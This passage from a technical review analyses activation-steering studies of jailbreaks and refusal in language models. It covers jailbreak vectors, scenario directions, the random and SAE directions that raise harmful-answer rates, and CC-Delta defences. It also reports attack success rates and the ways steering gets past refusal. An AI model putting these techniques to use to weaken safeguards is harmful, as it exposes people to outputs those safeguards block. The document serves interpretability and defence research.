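Two years earlier, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery had run a steering experiment that included several of these missing pieces, using older chat models. They computed a *jailbreak vector* for each of 25 types of jailbreak. A jailbreak vector is a scenario direction under another name, although some of the types, such as a change of language, aren't strictly scenarios.

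Activations from similar kinds of jailbreak clustered together, but the vectors of different types also resembled each other, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This looks like a lot of overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity very close to zero.

Ball and colleagues then added the vectors to harmful requests and had the models write answers. In Qwen 14B, 27% to 93% of the answers were harmful, depending on the type of jailbreak the vector came from. A random vector produced no harmful answers. This is much better evidence of sufficiency than a lower refusal score, because the models gave harmful answers to requests that contained no jailbreak text. As in Peng and colleagues' table, some types yield far more effective directions than others.

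They also tested the reverse, subtracting the vectors while the models processed jailbreaks that had succeeded. The success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Starting from successful jailbreaks creates the same bias as starting from high refusal scores, since a success rate of 100% can only go down. Here the bias can be measured with random vectors, which lowered the success rate to between 57% and 71%, a drop of 29 to 43 percentage points. The jailbreak vectors lowered it by at least 43 points more.

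A vector from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types with quite different wording. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism, and the published version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* from March 2026 keeps that conclusion. They suggest that jailbreaks work by reducing the model's perception of harm. This is probably not the full explanation, because larger reductions in the harmfulness reading did not correspond to higher ASR.

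The researchers also restored refusal by subtracting a vector derived from a jailbreak labelled "italian", which had been ineffective. This makes it harder to claim that the vectors represent how jailbreaks succeed, since an ineffective jailbreak shouldn't produce such a vector.

Simple arithmetic probably explains much of this. Let A and B be the average activations under two types of jailbreak, and P the average on plain requests. The two jailbreak vectors are A − P and B − P. Both contain −P, so they overlap even if the jailbreaks have nothing in common. For example, take three averages at right angles to each other:

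A = (5, 0, 0), B = (0, 5, 0), P = (0, 0, 5)

The vectors are A − P = (5, 0, −5) and B − P = (0, 5, −5). Their dot product is 25 and each has length √50, so their cosine is 25/50 = 0.5, the middle of the 0.4 to 0.6 range that Ball and colleagues found. Real activations aren't this tidy, and real jailbreaks surely have something in common, but cosines in that range don't show it.

The same arithmetic explains the Italian result. Subtracting A − P from an activation means subtracting A and adding P, and P is the average activation for plain harmful requests, which these models usually refuse. Subtracting any vector built this way will therefore push a jailbreak back towards refusal, even if the vector comes from a jailbreak that never worked.

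*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found a similarly large gap between jailbreak and random directions in a model that accepts images as well as text. Adding a jailbreak direction to refused requests gave an ASR of 68% to 80%, against about 1% for a random direction. But the researchers computed the jailbreak direction from the difference between jailbroken and refused samples, so it is close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed, which is already known to lower refusal. Scenario directions are a harder test because they are computed without regard to whether the model refused.

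### Undoing a scenario's effect

Peng and colleagues tested only sufficiency, not necessity. Ball and colleagues' subtraction comes closer to testing necessity but doesn't quite do so, because steering strongly enough towards refusal can restore it regardless of what lowered it. Restoring refusal this way therefore doesn't identify the cause of the drop.

A better method is to restore the values the model would have had without the scenario. Chowdhury and colleagues did this after splitting each roleplay scenario into three parts: a persona, a situation, and closing instructions about the task and the answer. They first tested every combination of parts. Averaged over four models, adding the situation to a prompt with the closing instructions raised the ASR by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to a prompt with the situation raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona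 to a prompt with both raised it by another 12.4 points.

The researchers then edited the activations at the template tokens that open the reply. One edit was a steering test much like those above, but it used separate requests to build the steering direction and to test it. They computed the average shift in activations that a part of the scenario causes, then subtracted that shift, scaled by a chosen strength, while leaving the text in the prompt. In each row of the table, the rest of the scenario stays the same when the part is added.

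| Part whose shift the researchers reversed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation, no persona | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Situation, with persona | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Closing instructions, no persona | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Closing instructions, with persona | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |

The numbers are changes in ASR, in percentage points, on held-out requests. The edit lowered ASR in all four models when the prompt had no persona. The effect was smaller in every model when a persona was present, and it mostly disappeared in Qwen3. Because the effect depends this much on the rest of the prompt, it's hard to say that a situation has a single direction.

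Reversing the situation's shift restored refusal, but it also made the models refuse more of the matched harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In Gemma especially, the edit seems to increase refusal in general rather than repair the model's response to harm. Peng and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so their experiment can't show whether their directions act specifically on refusal of harmful requests.

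In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads. They kept the full prompt, again without a persona, but gave three heads in layer 15 the outputs those heads had produced when the situation was missing. The ASR fell by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6), and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't reproduce the fall. The reverse edit, which inserted the heads' outputs from the prompt with the situation into a run without it, had a weaker effect, raising the ASR by 20.5 points. For three heads in layer 12 that matter to the closing instructions, the corresponding edits lowered the ASR by 29.5 points and raised it by only 1.2.

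In this model, these internal changes came closer to being necessary than sufficient, as we'd expect if several changes have to occur together. An experiment that only adds directions to plain requests, like that of Peng and colleagues, could completely miss a change that lowers refusal only in combination with others. This may be why the meeting-minutes and language directions had so little effect, though these framings may not have lowered refusal much as text either. The paper's table doesn't give refusal scores for the real scenarios, but Peng and colleagues do compare steering with the actual text for one document format and find a similar fall in the score.

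Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, examined the direction that a roleplay scenario adds in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating this whole direction alone didn't restore refusal. The direction had a cosine of +0.65 with the refusal direction, which is surprising because the cosine would be negative if roleplay lowered refusal by pushing activations against the refusal direction.

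With this much overlap, ablation removes some of the refusal signal as well. Take an activation that lies exactly along the unit refusal direction r, and remove its component along a unit scenario direction s:

refusal component left = 1 − (r·s)² = 1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58

Ablating the roleplay direction was meant to restore refusal, but it also removed about 42% of the activation's refusal component. The ablation's failure to restore refusal therefore doesn't show that the roleplay direction was irrelevant.

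The positive cosine is still hard to reconcile with the table from Peng and colleagues, where a role direction lowered the same model's refusal score by 11.6 points. Bosco and Srinivasan define their refusal direction as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly represent harm, and a roleplay prompt could well seem more harmful than the plain request it contains. The two studies also used different scenarios and different methods of locating refusal. The effect of adding a scenario direction can't be predicted from its cosine with a refusal direction.

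### Whether each scenario has its own direction

The name "scenario direction" suggests that fiction has one direction, code another and tables a third. The overlap among jailbreak vectors makes this doubtful. Any set of such vectors, scaled to the same length, can be split into a part they share and a part that belongs to each:

sᵢ = c + uᵢ

Here c is the average of all the vectors, and uᵢ is what remains of scenario i's vector after subtracting c. If n unit vectors all have pairwise cosine ρ, c accounts for a fraction (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of each vector's squared length. With 25 vectors and cosines of 0.5, that is 13/25, or 52%. So when a researcher steers along "the fiction direction", about half of the steering vector, by this measure, could be shared with every other type of jailbreak.

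This matters for Peng and colleagues because all twelve of their directions are differences from the same 200 plain requests. Adding one moves a request towards the scenario and away from typical plain harmful requests, which the model usually refuses. Moving away from those requests could lower refusal by itself, whatever the scenario. Steering with c alone and then with each uᵢ alone would separate the two effects. Peng and colleagues report neither this test nor the cosines between their twelve directions.

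But the twelve changes in their table range from −0.04 to −11.88 at the same strength. They would be similar if the shared part caused all of them and made up a similar share of every direction. So either the parts specific to each scenario matter a great deal, or the shared part is much larger in some directions than in others. The results are compatible with both explanations, and the first would support Peng and colleagues.

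*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) analyzed how safety training changes a model's activations. It found that a dominant direction and several others at right angles to it predict refusal. One of these other directions, at layer 14, was associated with words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical". A direction tied to fictional wording therefore seems to be separate from the main refusal direction, at least in the model studied. The association with these words doesn't establish that the direction lowers refusal, or that fictional framing works mainly through it.

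Probes trained on some types of jailbreak usually predict others poorly, which also counts against a single mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) tested probes on the ten most successful attacks in its data, leaving out one attack at a time during training. The probes were accurate on attacks they had seen, but their mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and often worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred better. The paper's 2025 version concludes that different jailbreaks have distinct internal mechanisms, nearly the opposite of Ball and colleagues' conclusion.

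The findings conflict less than the conclusions do. A probe has to distinguish prompts that succeed from prompts that fail, and a component that all jailbreak prompts share doesn't help with that. But subtracting a vector with a large −P component pushes any jailbreak back towards plain harmful requests, however that jailbreak worked. We would therefore see transfer between jailbreak types whether they shared one mechanism or had many mechanisms and a common baseline. The probe results favor the second explanation, as do the three different patterns of harm and refusal that Chua and colleagues found for persona framing, rewritten requests and code.

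Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same jailbreak strategy may work through different concepts for different requests, such as one about violence and one about a cyberattack, so they look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak. In a Llama chat model, their method restored refusal with six changes on average. If they are right, averaging over 200 requests loses important information, and a scenario direction could lower the mean refusal score without describing how the scenario works on any particular request.

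## What unrelated directions do to refusal

When refusal falls after steering along a fiction direction, the cause could be fiction or just the disturbance that any large vector causes. Steering along directions unrelated to the scenario can separate the two, but Peng and colleagues didn't report such a test. Ball and colleagues tried a random vector in Qwen 14B, and it produced no harmful answers. That is reassuring, but a random vector's effect depends on the model, the layer, the strength and which vector happens to be drawn.

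### A thousand random directions

A much larger test comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each one to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. They set the strength relative to the model's own activations:

α = c × μ

Here μ is the average norm of the activations at the steered layer. The main test used c = 0.75 at the middle layer, which lowered Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test by less than 1%. Llama gave no harmful answers without steering, but an average of 4.6% of its answers were harmful when it was steered. For Qwen2.5-7B, steered at c = 0.5, the average was 3.8%. A judge model scored the answers and counted gibberish as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge model had labeled harmful and agreed with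 94 of the labels.

The researchers then steered with 1,000 SAE features instead of random directions, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was again 4.6%. This match is partly a coincidence, because the features came from layer 19 and the random directions were added at layer 16, where steering works better. When the researchers compared the two on a single request at the same layer and strength, the features' ASR was 1 to 4 percentage points higher.

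The most effective features had harmless meanings. One, labeled as modal verbs that express possibility, worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Others among the strongest concerned brand identity and offering a list of options. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar result for vectors learned entirely from benign data. Vectors meant to make a model more compliant, or to make it write in JSON, also weakened refusal and made jailbreaks more successful. Because JSON is a document format, this gives some support to the idea that format directions lower refusal, but so many other directions do the same that the effect may not be specific to format.

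Korznikov and colleagues stress that 817 of the 1,000 features overcame refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five. These counts mostly reflect the average success rate. If every feature had the same independent 4.6% chance on every request, about 991 would work at least once and about 490 at least five times. Random directions did slightly better than the features, with 387 working on at least five requests. A feature that works on 35 requests is stronger evidence that features differ, because equal chances would almost never produce one. Directions do differ in how much they affect refusal, but their labels are a poor guide to which ones affect it most.

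The paper's numbers changed between versions, and the revised figures are the ones to use. The ASR for random directions was 2–27% in an earlier version, depending on the model and prompt, and is 1–13% in the revised version. The counts of harmful features also changed, and one figure caption still gives 668 as the number of features that work on at least five requests, while the text gives 353.

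A feature that worked on a request from one category of harm was usually not much more likely than average to work on a request from another. A scenario that lowers refusal in general should transfer better, so measuring transfer between requests in the scenario experiment could help distinguish a scenario direction from an arbitrary one.

Random steering of Llama worked best around layer 16 and much less well in later layers. This suggests that an arbitrary vector would rarely change the model's answer at layer 27, where Peng and colleagues steered. That somewhat strengthens their evidence, but they measured the refusal score, which can change a lot even when the answer stays the same.

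### Why meaning doesn't matter to the arithmetic

For a small push, calculus gives the change in any score that depends smoothly on the activations:

change in refusal score ≈ α × (v · g)

The vector g is the score's gradient, which gives how fast the score changes as each entry of the activation changes. If an experimenter adds v at several tokens, g is the sum of the gradients at those tokens. The formula is *first-order*, meaning it ignores terms in α² and above.

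The formula does not depend on what v represents. Suppose activations have three entries, and the third tracks whether the text is in Portuguese. The refusal score depends only on the first two, with g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An SAE might learn a Portuguese feature with the decoder direction v = (−0.1, 0, 0.995). This direction is almost entirely about Portuguese, but v · g = −0.06, so adding it at a strength of 100 lowers the refusal score by 6. In a real example from Korznikov and colleagues, steering Llama with a Portuguese feature changed a refusal into a harmful answer.

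The formula also gives a rough idea of what random directions would have done in the experiment of Peng and colleagues. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A random vector of length 100 would therefore change the score by about

100 × ‖g‖ / 64

Nobody has published ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, but the largest fall in the scenario table, 11.88 points, gives a rough lower limit. If the direction that produced this fall pointed exactly against the gradient, ‖g‖ was about 0.12 and a typical random direction would move the score by only 0.19 points. If its cosine with the gradient was −0.1, ‖g‖ was about 1.2 and a typical random direction would move the score by 1.9 points. The largest fall would still be much larger than that, but the four falls between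 1.3 and 2.2 points would look like noise. The formula is unreliable for a push this large, so these estimates are a reason to run the control but can't replace it.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

If the formula is roughly right, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction should predict how it changes refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested this with nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. Each was the average difference in activations between multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and answers that showed its opposite.

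The researchers steered six chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 times each vector's length. They used the JailbreakBench requests, both plain and inside two simple attack templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression. On plain requests, the ASR usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. The trait's meaning was again a poor predictor of the effect. For example, steering towards coordination with other AIs made the models refuse more, although that trait sounds more risky than safe.

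For every vector, Li and colleagues computed how steeply ASR rose with strength:

slope = [ASR(+1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

For each model, they then fitted a line to predict this slope from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
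| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main claim rests on prefix injection, where the overlap accounts for at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in the smallest. The other columns follow this pattern less closely. The smallest model also shows the relationship under refusal suppression, and R² drops to about 0.6 for Gemma and for Qwen 14B in one setting each. Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, so none of these figures is precise. But the relationship appears in 17 of the 18 cells, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

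A correlation doesn't show that the overlap changes the ASR, so Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from each vector and steered with what remained. The average size of the change in ASR shrank by only 11% in the smallest model and by 15% to 25% in the others, so the overlap can't account for all of the change. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

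A component can predict nearly all the differences between vectors but cause only a fifth of the effect if it varies together with another component that has a larger effect. Suppose a vector changes ASR by a + 4b, where a is its component against the refusal direction and b is its component along some other direction relevant to refusal. Three vectors with a = b = 1, 2 and −1 would change ASR by 5, 10 and −5. The value of a predicts these changes perfectly, but removing that component leaves changes of 4, 8 and −4, which is 80% of the effect.

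Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues had reported, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. Either would explain the result. The overlap is therefore a good indicator of a vector's effect on refusal but contributes little to that effect.

### From the added vector to the reply

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B with vectors made to control refusal, and traced how those vectors affected the output. For each prompt, they compared a steered run with an unsteered one and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in the next token. Keeping about 10% of the connections at their steered values and restoring the rest to their unsteered values preserved 85% of the effect. Keeping random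 sets of connections twice that size preserved less than 10%.

Within this network, attention does something surprisingly simple. An attention head computes *scores*, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and *values*, which are the content it draws. Cheng and colleagues froze one or the other at its unsteered setting while steering continued:

| Intervention | Average loss of steering performance |
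|---|---|
| Freeze attention scores | 8.8% |
| Freeze attention values | 64% |
| Remove the added vector from the values' input | 47% |
| Remove the added vector from the MLPs' input | 45% |

Steering barely depends on changing where the heads look. It works mostly by changing what they pick up there, and through the MLPs.

This helps to explain how Peng and colleagues could steer only the user's tokens and see the score fall at a template token they hadn't touched. Leaving normalisation aside, a head whose attention weights stay fixed adds this to the output at the template token:

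α × (share of attention on the steered tokens) × vW

The matrix W is the fixed transformation the head applies to its input. If the head gives 30% of its attention to the user's text and α is 100, it adds 30 × vW. This holds for any v, including a random one. Whether refusal then falls depends on the effect of vW later in the model. For the refusal vectors, Cheng and colleagues identified the words that vW promotes, which for one head in Gemma were close to "forbidden".

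Normalisation makes a further effect possible. Before each attention and MLP step, these models divide the activation by its overall size. A large added vector increases that size, so everything already in the activation shrinks. If v is at right angles to the activation h and c times as long, the length grows from ‖h‖ to

‖h‖ × √(1 + c²)

At c = 0.75, the strength in the main test of Korznikov and colleagues, the square root is 1.25, so every existing signal, including any signal for refusal, shrinks to 80% of its normal strength. At c = 2, each shrinks to 45%. This shrinkage depends on the square of c, so it is the same whether v or −v is added, and the first-order formula does not include it.

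Cheng and colleagues derived the rescaling but studied only vectors made for refusal, so its contribution to the random-direction results is an inference. It would fit the result in Llama, where random directions had their highest ASR on a single request, 18%, at c = 2, the strongest setting. In Falcon3-7B, though, the ASR peaked at 3% at c = 0.75, and stronger steering produced nonsense.

### Why the two studies disagree about the refusal direction

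Korznikov and colleagues compared their 30 most effective features with a refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.027. They concluded that steering doesn't work by pushing against that direction, whereas Li and colleagues concluded that overlap with the refusal direction is what makes steering unsafe. The apparent conflict is mostly a result of how they set up their tests, although both used JailbreakBench and the same general method.

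The most obvious difference is that the trait vectors overlap clearly with the refusal direction, some positively and some negatively, while the SAE features barely overlap with it (chance alone gives cosines of around 0.016 in Llama). A relationship between overlap and ASR can't show up among vectors that all have nearly the same overlap, and comparing only the 30 most effective features narrows the range further.

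The outcome measures also reflect different effects. Korznikov and colleagues started from an ASR of zero, which can only rise, so any disruption of refusal counts as a success. Li and colleagues subtracted the ASR at −1.5 from the ASR at +1.5. This cancels any effect that v and −v share, such as shrinking existing signals, and leaves the part that depends on direction. Their measure is well suited to detecting a role for the refusal direction, but it would miss a general disturbance.

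The prompts probably matter too. A plain request that a model always refuses may need a large push, whereas an attack template can bring many requests so close to the point where the model answers that a small component along the refusal direction determines whether it does. The layers also differ, and a refusal direction that works at one layer may not be the relevant one at another. Li and colleagues steered at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2, where the trait vectors worked best, while the SAE features came from layer 19 of a different Llama model.

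The two results are compatible because a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction changes refusal partly through that overlap, and a large vector with no such overlap can sometimes change it anyway. The low cosines rule out the simplest explanation for the SAE features, which is that they overlap with the refusal direction. But they don't show that the features work only by disturbing the model, because the gradient of refusal can differ from any one refusal direction. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other worked through largely the same connections.

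Korznikov and colleagues' own results suggest that successful random directions share something. They averaged 20 random directions that each worked on the same request. Across models, the average vector had about four times the ASR of ordinary random directions on the other 99 requests, although it did worse in Qwen2.5-32B. If each of the 20 directions had a small component against the gradient, averaging them would cancel much of the rest, and the average's cosine with the gradient would be up to √20, or about 4.5, times larger. If they had instead succeeded through unrelated disturbances, their average would be just another random direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) also found that the choice of direction matters. The method rotates activations within a plane, and in most models it controlled refusal less well when one of the plane's two directions was random.

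### A matched control for the scenario experiment

A control for Peng and colleagues' experiment should first compare the steering strength of 100 with the size of the activations, because the number can't be interpreted on its own. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends stating strength as a fraction of the activation norm, because norms differ between models. Norms also grow with depth, as *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for Gemma 2 2B, so a strength of 100 is a different intervention at layer 27 than at layer 12.

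This is easy to check by running the plain requests through Llama, recording the activation norm at every user token at layer 27, and taking the average. The average should exclude the first token of the prompt, because *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that its norm in Llama models is unlike the others. An average should be a fair summary of the remaining tokens, since in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of last-token norms in this model's later layers was at most 8% of their mean.

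A steering strength of 100 at layer 27 may be too high. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steered the same model towards talking about the Eiffel Tower and found that the best strength was about half the typical activation norm. At layer 15, strengths of 8 to 11 worked, depending on the prompt, and anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The strengths that worked suggest a typical norm of roughly 20 at that layer. For 100 to be half the norm at layer 27, the norm there would have to be about 200. Norms grow with depth, but a tenfold increase over twelve layers would be surprising.

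Louapre steered the model while it was writing, which may be more disruptive than steering only while it reads the user's text. Still, Peng and colleagues generated no text, so they wouldn't have noticed if steering had reduced the model's output to gibberish. The refusal probe returns a score even when the model can no longer write a sentence.

The obvious comparison directions, random vectors of length 100, may be too weak a test. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) showed this with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, which it compared with 320 directions of each of three kinds. The sycophancy vector had an effect of 4.23 on the paper's scale.

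| Comparison directions | Typical size of cosine with the real vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of them exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0.014 | 2.35 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 0.34 | 3.84 |
| Same paired data, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 0.58 | 4.12 |

The vector looks very strong compared with fully random directions, but it is only slightly ahead of directions built from the same data, and four of those 320 beat it. However, all four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the vector, so those comparisons were largely between the vector and itself.

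Randomly reversing the signs of the paired differences would work even less well for scenarios. A fixed scenario probably shifts every request in much the same way, so reversing some of the differences leaves mostly the same direction. For example, if the differences are (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0), reversing the second gives a sum of (10, 2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the original average.

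A better comparison would place the same 200 requests in a neutral context, meaning harmless text that matches the scenario in length and final token but doesn't lower refusal when the model reads it. A direction computed in the same way from these prompts would share the scenario direction's length effects, final token and movement away from plain harmful requests. If steering along it lowered the refusal score as much as steering along the fiction direction does, fiction wouldn't explain the drop.

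Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, κ (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). For small changes the first-order formula becomes

change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

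where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. With κ fixed, a direction can no longer do well just by disrupting everything.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the average effect of five random vectors of matching length. Five are enough to estimate an average, but not to show that a result is rare. If a scenario direction has a larger effect than all B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 1/6 for five. Testing twelve scenarios at an overall level of 5% requires p-values of at most 0.05/12, and therefore at least 239 random directions. This takes little compute, since each direction needs only a forward pass on 50 requests and no generated text.

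All of these directions should go in at layer 27, at the same tokens and on the same requests, with some low-scoring requests added to expose regression to the mean. Each should also go in with its sign reversed, which separates the effect of the direction from the effect of the disturbance:

directional part = [change(+v) − change(−v)] / 2

disturbance = [change(+v) + change(−v)] / 2

Suppose that adding the fiction direction lowers the refusal score by 6 and subtracting it lowers the score by 2. The disturbance is the average of the two changes, −4, and the directional part is the remaining −2. Two thirds of the apparent effect of fiction would then come from pushing the activations hard in either direction.

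## Sparse autoencoder studies of refusal

Korznikov and colleagues found that adding an arbitrary SAE feature lowers refusal about as often as adding a random direction, so researchers need a good way to choose features that matter to refusal. They have compared the same request with and without a scenario, counted how often features fire on refused prompts, and followed the gradient of refusal back to earlier layers. Their findings depend heavily on the method.

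### Comparing the same request with and without a scenario

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, wanted a defence against jailbreaks. With their method, CC-Delta, they look for features that change when a harmful request is placed in a scenario, and then push those features back. They run the request alone and inside the scenario, encode the activations with an SAE, and keep only the tokens of the request itself. For each feature they compute

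δ = mean activation in the request alone − mean activation in the same tokens inside the scenario

The wording of the request is identical, so any difference comes from the text before it. Instructions placed after the request do not affect δ, even though Chowdhury and colleagues found that closing instructions can raise ASR by more than 50 points.

The training data were 2,020 pairs, made from 404 requests and five scenarios (four built around a role and one around a document format). The researchers first dropped every SAE feature that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since such a change probably reflects layout. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the nonzero differences by size and compares the sums of the positive and negative ranks. For differences of 5, 3, 2 and −1, the positive ranks sum to 9 and the negative ones to 1. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has about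 131,000 features, so a test that wrongly passes 5% of them would pass more than 6,000 by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to tighten the threshold so that only about 5% of the features that passed should be false positives. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the test treats all pairs as independent even though each request appears in five of them.

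Finally, they ranked the surviving features by

R = |median of δ| / standard deviation of δ

Using the median makes CC-Delta favour features that many scenarios change over those specific to one. For example, a feature that is weaker by 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2 in the five scenarios would have a median of 2. A feature that is stronger by 10 in the document format but unchanged in the other four scenarios would have a median of 0 and go to the bottom of the list. A roleplay feature could still rank highly, because four of the five scenarios involve a role.

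To steer, the researchers take the top features and add back their average change:

h → h + α × Σ Δ_f d_f

Here Δ_f is the average of δ for feature f, d_f is the feature's decoder direction, and the sum runs over the chosen features. Summing over all features would give approximately the scenario direction for these tokens, with its sign reversed. The SAE therefore serves only to select which parts of the scenario direction to keep. After that, the intervention is a single fixed vector and the SAE no longer has to run.

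Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models against twelve attacks, half of which reword the request, and a thirteenth that adapts to each model. They compared it with *dense steering*, which adds an average difference computed from the raw activations. In the table, a score of 100 means no harmful answers. The first three columns of scores show each method at its safest setting that loses at most 10 points each in general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. In the last three columns, the limit is 25 points each.

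| Model | Twelve attacks: unsteered | CC-Delta | Dense | Adaptive attack: unsteered | CC-Delta | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 22.0 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 17.3 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

CC-Delta did better in every comparison, but its lead in Gemma 9B on the twelve attacks is only 0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it clearly outperforms dense steering on all four models. In Llama, a safety reminder in the prompt scored 77.3, higher than CC-Delta, while barely reducing other abilities. The results on the adaptive attack are more impressive. Features chosen from five scenarios also helped against rewritten requests, so the features can't just reflect the layout of those five prompts.

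Effective steering often required tens to hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE defences did poorly partly because they used only a handful. Searches that test features one at a time may also miss an effect that needs fifty features together.

They also tested the method in Llama with parts removed. Removing either the token matching or the statistical filter made the model lose more general ability for the same gain in safety, and with both removed, it became safe only when it was nearly useless. Token matching didn't help dense steering, and the researchers suspect this is because dense steering depends on information from the scenario's own tokens.

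All of Llama's top 25 features were weaker inside the scenarios, and only six fired there at all. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features of the original request instead of introducing new ones. The top feature's description concerns laws on free speech, which seems relevant, but others oddly concern musicians, health drinks and Java code. The twelve highest-ranked features also had similar average activations on the plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.9.

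Unrelated features that fire at the same strength and disappear together may be responding to something other than harm. They may be responding to position, since a plain request starts near the beginning of the prompt and a request inside a scenario usually doesn't. The TopK rule in Llama's SAE could also explain the disappearance, since a feature whose value stays at 5 can drop out when another rises from 4 to 6 and takes its place. Placing neutral text of the same length as the scenario before the request would test both explanations.

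### Counting how often features fire

Joad and colleagues investigated whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They gathered prompts for 11 kinds, without using scenarios. Six of these kinds concern safety or content policy. The others include requests that a model can't carry out, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

They read the SAE features at the token just before the reply and scored each feature by

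separation = share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires − share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires

"Harmful" here covers every prompt the model should decline, including unclear ones. If a feature fires on 80% of refused prompts and 10% of answered ones, its separation is 0.7, regardless of how strongly it fires. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring features to get a steering direction. They also computed an ordinary difference in means for each kind.

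The 11 difference-in-means directions were clearly distinct in Gemma 2 9B, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and a few near zero. Directions from different samples of the same kind were nearly identical, so the differences aren't sampling noise. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

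The main comparison exaggerates this similarity because it uses very strong steering. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. Weaker steering is more informative. At a strength of 10, refusal across directions ranged from 89% to 97% for harmful prompts and from 20% to 29% for harmless ones, which does look like a shared trade-off. At 30, refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, so equal strengths moved the model by different amounts. These figures are a little suspect, though, because the paper reports that the unsteered model refused 50% of harmless prompts, which would mean that adding a refusal direction at strength 10 made it refuse fewer of them.

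The wording of the refusals changed more reliably. In Gemma, steering with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that cited the model's limits as an AI, while most of the safety directions produced refusals that cited harm or the law. Llama's refusals were less consistent and often cited safety even when the direction came from another kind of refusal.

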